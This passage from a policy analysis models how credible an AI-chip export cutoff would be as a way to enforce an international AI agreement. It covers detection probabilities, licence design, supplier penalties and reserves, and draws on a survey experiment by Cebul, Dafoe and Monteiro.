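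The weakest step in carrying out the threat would limit its credibility. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of detecting a breach, a council then has a 75% chance of confirming it, and the suppliers have a 70% chance of stopping the chips. A country that cheats would then face a 42% chance of a cutoff. If a cutoff would cost the country 100, obeying the rules costs 30 and *q* is 10%, it would slightly prefer to obey. If the suppliers' chance of acting fell to 60%, it would prefer to cheat. If China had a veto in the council, the chance of a finding against China would be close to zero.

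Automatic triggers and short licences could make a cutoff threat more believable because governments would not have to decide whether to carry it out. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and its counterparts in other countries could issue licences that last three months. They would have to renew the licences for any country with a current compliance certificate and could not renew them for a country without one. Chipmakers could still lobby their governments to change the rule, but they would have to do so after an international body had found a breach.

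The penalty would be lopsided if the United States and China were both members. Other countries could not easily withhold chips from the United States, which already has chips and the companies that design them, although Taiwan could stop manufacturing. China would probably want a comparable penalty for American breaches, perhaps involving rare earths.

### Why the target may doubt that compliance will help

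In an AI agreement, a cutoff would also slow the violator's work on AI, possibly including the work that broke the rules. This raises the supplier's benefit from a cutoff, *b*, and makes the threat easier to believe. But a supplier that sees China as a rival might want to slow Chinese AI even if China obeyed every rule. If *b* is 10 and the supplier's cost, *c*, is 8 in both cases, the supplier gains 2 from a cutoff whether or not China complies, so the threat gives China no reason to comply.

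The agreement works better if the supplier gains more by cutting off a violator than by cutting off a compliant member. Suppose cutting off a violator is worth 7 to the supplier, because the violator's AI systems endanger everyone, and cutting off a compliant member is worth only 3. With *c* at 8 and *a* at 2, the supplier cuts off the violator, since 2 + 7 is greater than 8, but keeps supplying the compliant member, since 3 is less than 8. An agreement about a shared danger is therefore easier to support with chips than one meant mainly to preserve an American lead.

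If rivalry makes the two benefits equal, the supplier can make its assurance believable only by accepting a penalty for breaking it. Call this penalty *r*. The supplier carries out its threat if *a* + *b* is greater than *c*, and keeps its promise if *b* is less than *c* + *r*. Both conditions hold when:

*b* − *r* < *c* < *a* + *b*

With *b* at 10, *c* at 8 and *r* at 3, cutting off a compliant member would give the supplier a net payoff of −1, so it keeps sending chips. The threat against violators remains just as credible, because the supplier doesn't incur *r* when it cuts off a violator.

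Military power causes a similar problem, as Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). A stronger country can punish a refusal more easily, but it can also more easily make new demands after the target gives in. They suggest this helps explain why the United States often fails to coerce much weaker governments. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s, "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after receiving American assurances, but the United States helped attack its government in 2011.

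Cebul and colleagues tested their argument on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Participants read about a future crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. The researchers also varied whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. Participants rated the credibility of China's threat and of its assurance from 0 to 4.

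| What the participants read about China | Credibility of its threat | Credibility of its assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker in the region | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| Stronger in the region | 2.18 | 1.81 |
| Pressed Vietnam for more | 1.99 | 1.72 |
| Kept its agreement with Vietnam | 1.98 | 2.06 |

A record of keeping agreements made China's assurance more believable without weakening its threat, and made participants about 13% less willing to resist. Greater Chinese strength made the threat more believable and the assurance less so. It still made participants less willing to resist, because it helped the threat about twice as much as it hurt the assurance. But the typical participant thought China was only as likely as not to carry out its threat. Cebul and colleagues expect extra power to help less, and possibly to backfire, when a threat is already believable.

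The experiment applies only loosely to chips, because ordinary Americans judged an invented military crisis and the only evidence of restraint was one agreement. Still, it suggests a problem for Washington after November 2026. Chinese officials had just seen the United States impose an expensive cutoff, so further displays of toughness might add little to *p*. They had also seen new controls introduced during a truce, the kind of behaviour that made participants trust China less.

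The bills in Congress could add to the doubt, because a concession that satisfied the president would not stop Congress from passing them. When news emerged in July that all three might be added to the defence bill, China's embassy told the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In August, two senators introduced four more bills on Chinese technology, including tighter export controls (IANS, *US senators target China tech loopholes*, 2026).

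Most of the methods for strengthening a threat therefore need some protection for a target that complies.

| Method | Effect on the threat | Effect on the assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger with a waiver | Helps by raising *a* | Helps only if the law also forbids a cutoff without the trigger |
| Ban on the newest chips | Little, because the ban applies whatever China does | Hurts |
| Short licences | Help by raising *a* and limiting stockpiles | Hurt, unless renewal is automatic for a compliant target |
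| Standby buyers, compensation and magnet stocks | Help by lowering *c* | Hurt if *c* falls below *b* − *r* |
| Agreement among suppliers | Helps if the partners take part | Helps if they must all agree before a cutoff starts |
| Chip tracking | Helps by raising *L* | Can help prove compliance, but adds to fears of remote shutdown |

A supplier could create the penalty *r* by depositing money with a neutral country and forfeiting it if it cut off a member without a finding of breach. The members could also keep a reserve of chips, which would give a member in good standing some protection against a supplier that broke its word. Since 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency has held a similar reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a country that has obeyed its nuclear safeguards but lost its normal fuel supply for political reasons.

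A chip reserve would be harder to maintain than a uranium reserve, because uranium keeps its value as fuel for decades, while an AI chip falls behind newer ones within a few years. The suppliers would have to keep replacing the stock, so China would still depend on them for new chips. The reserve would also need to stay outside China until a supplier broke its promise. Otherwise, China could use the chips to withstand a cutoff imposed for breaking the rules.
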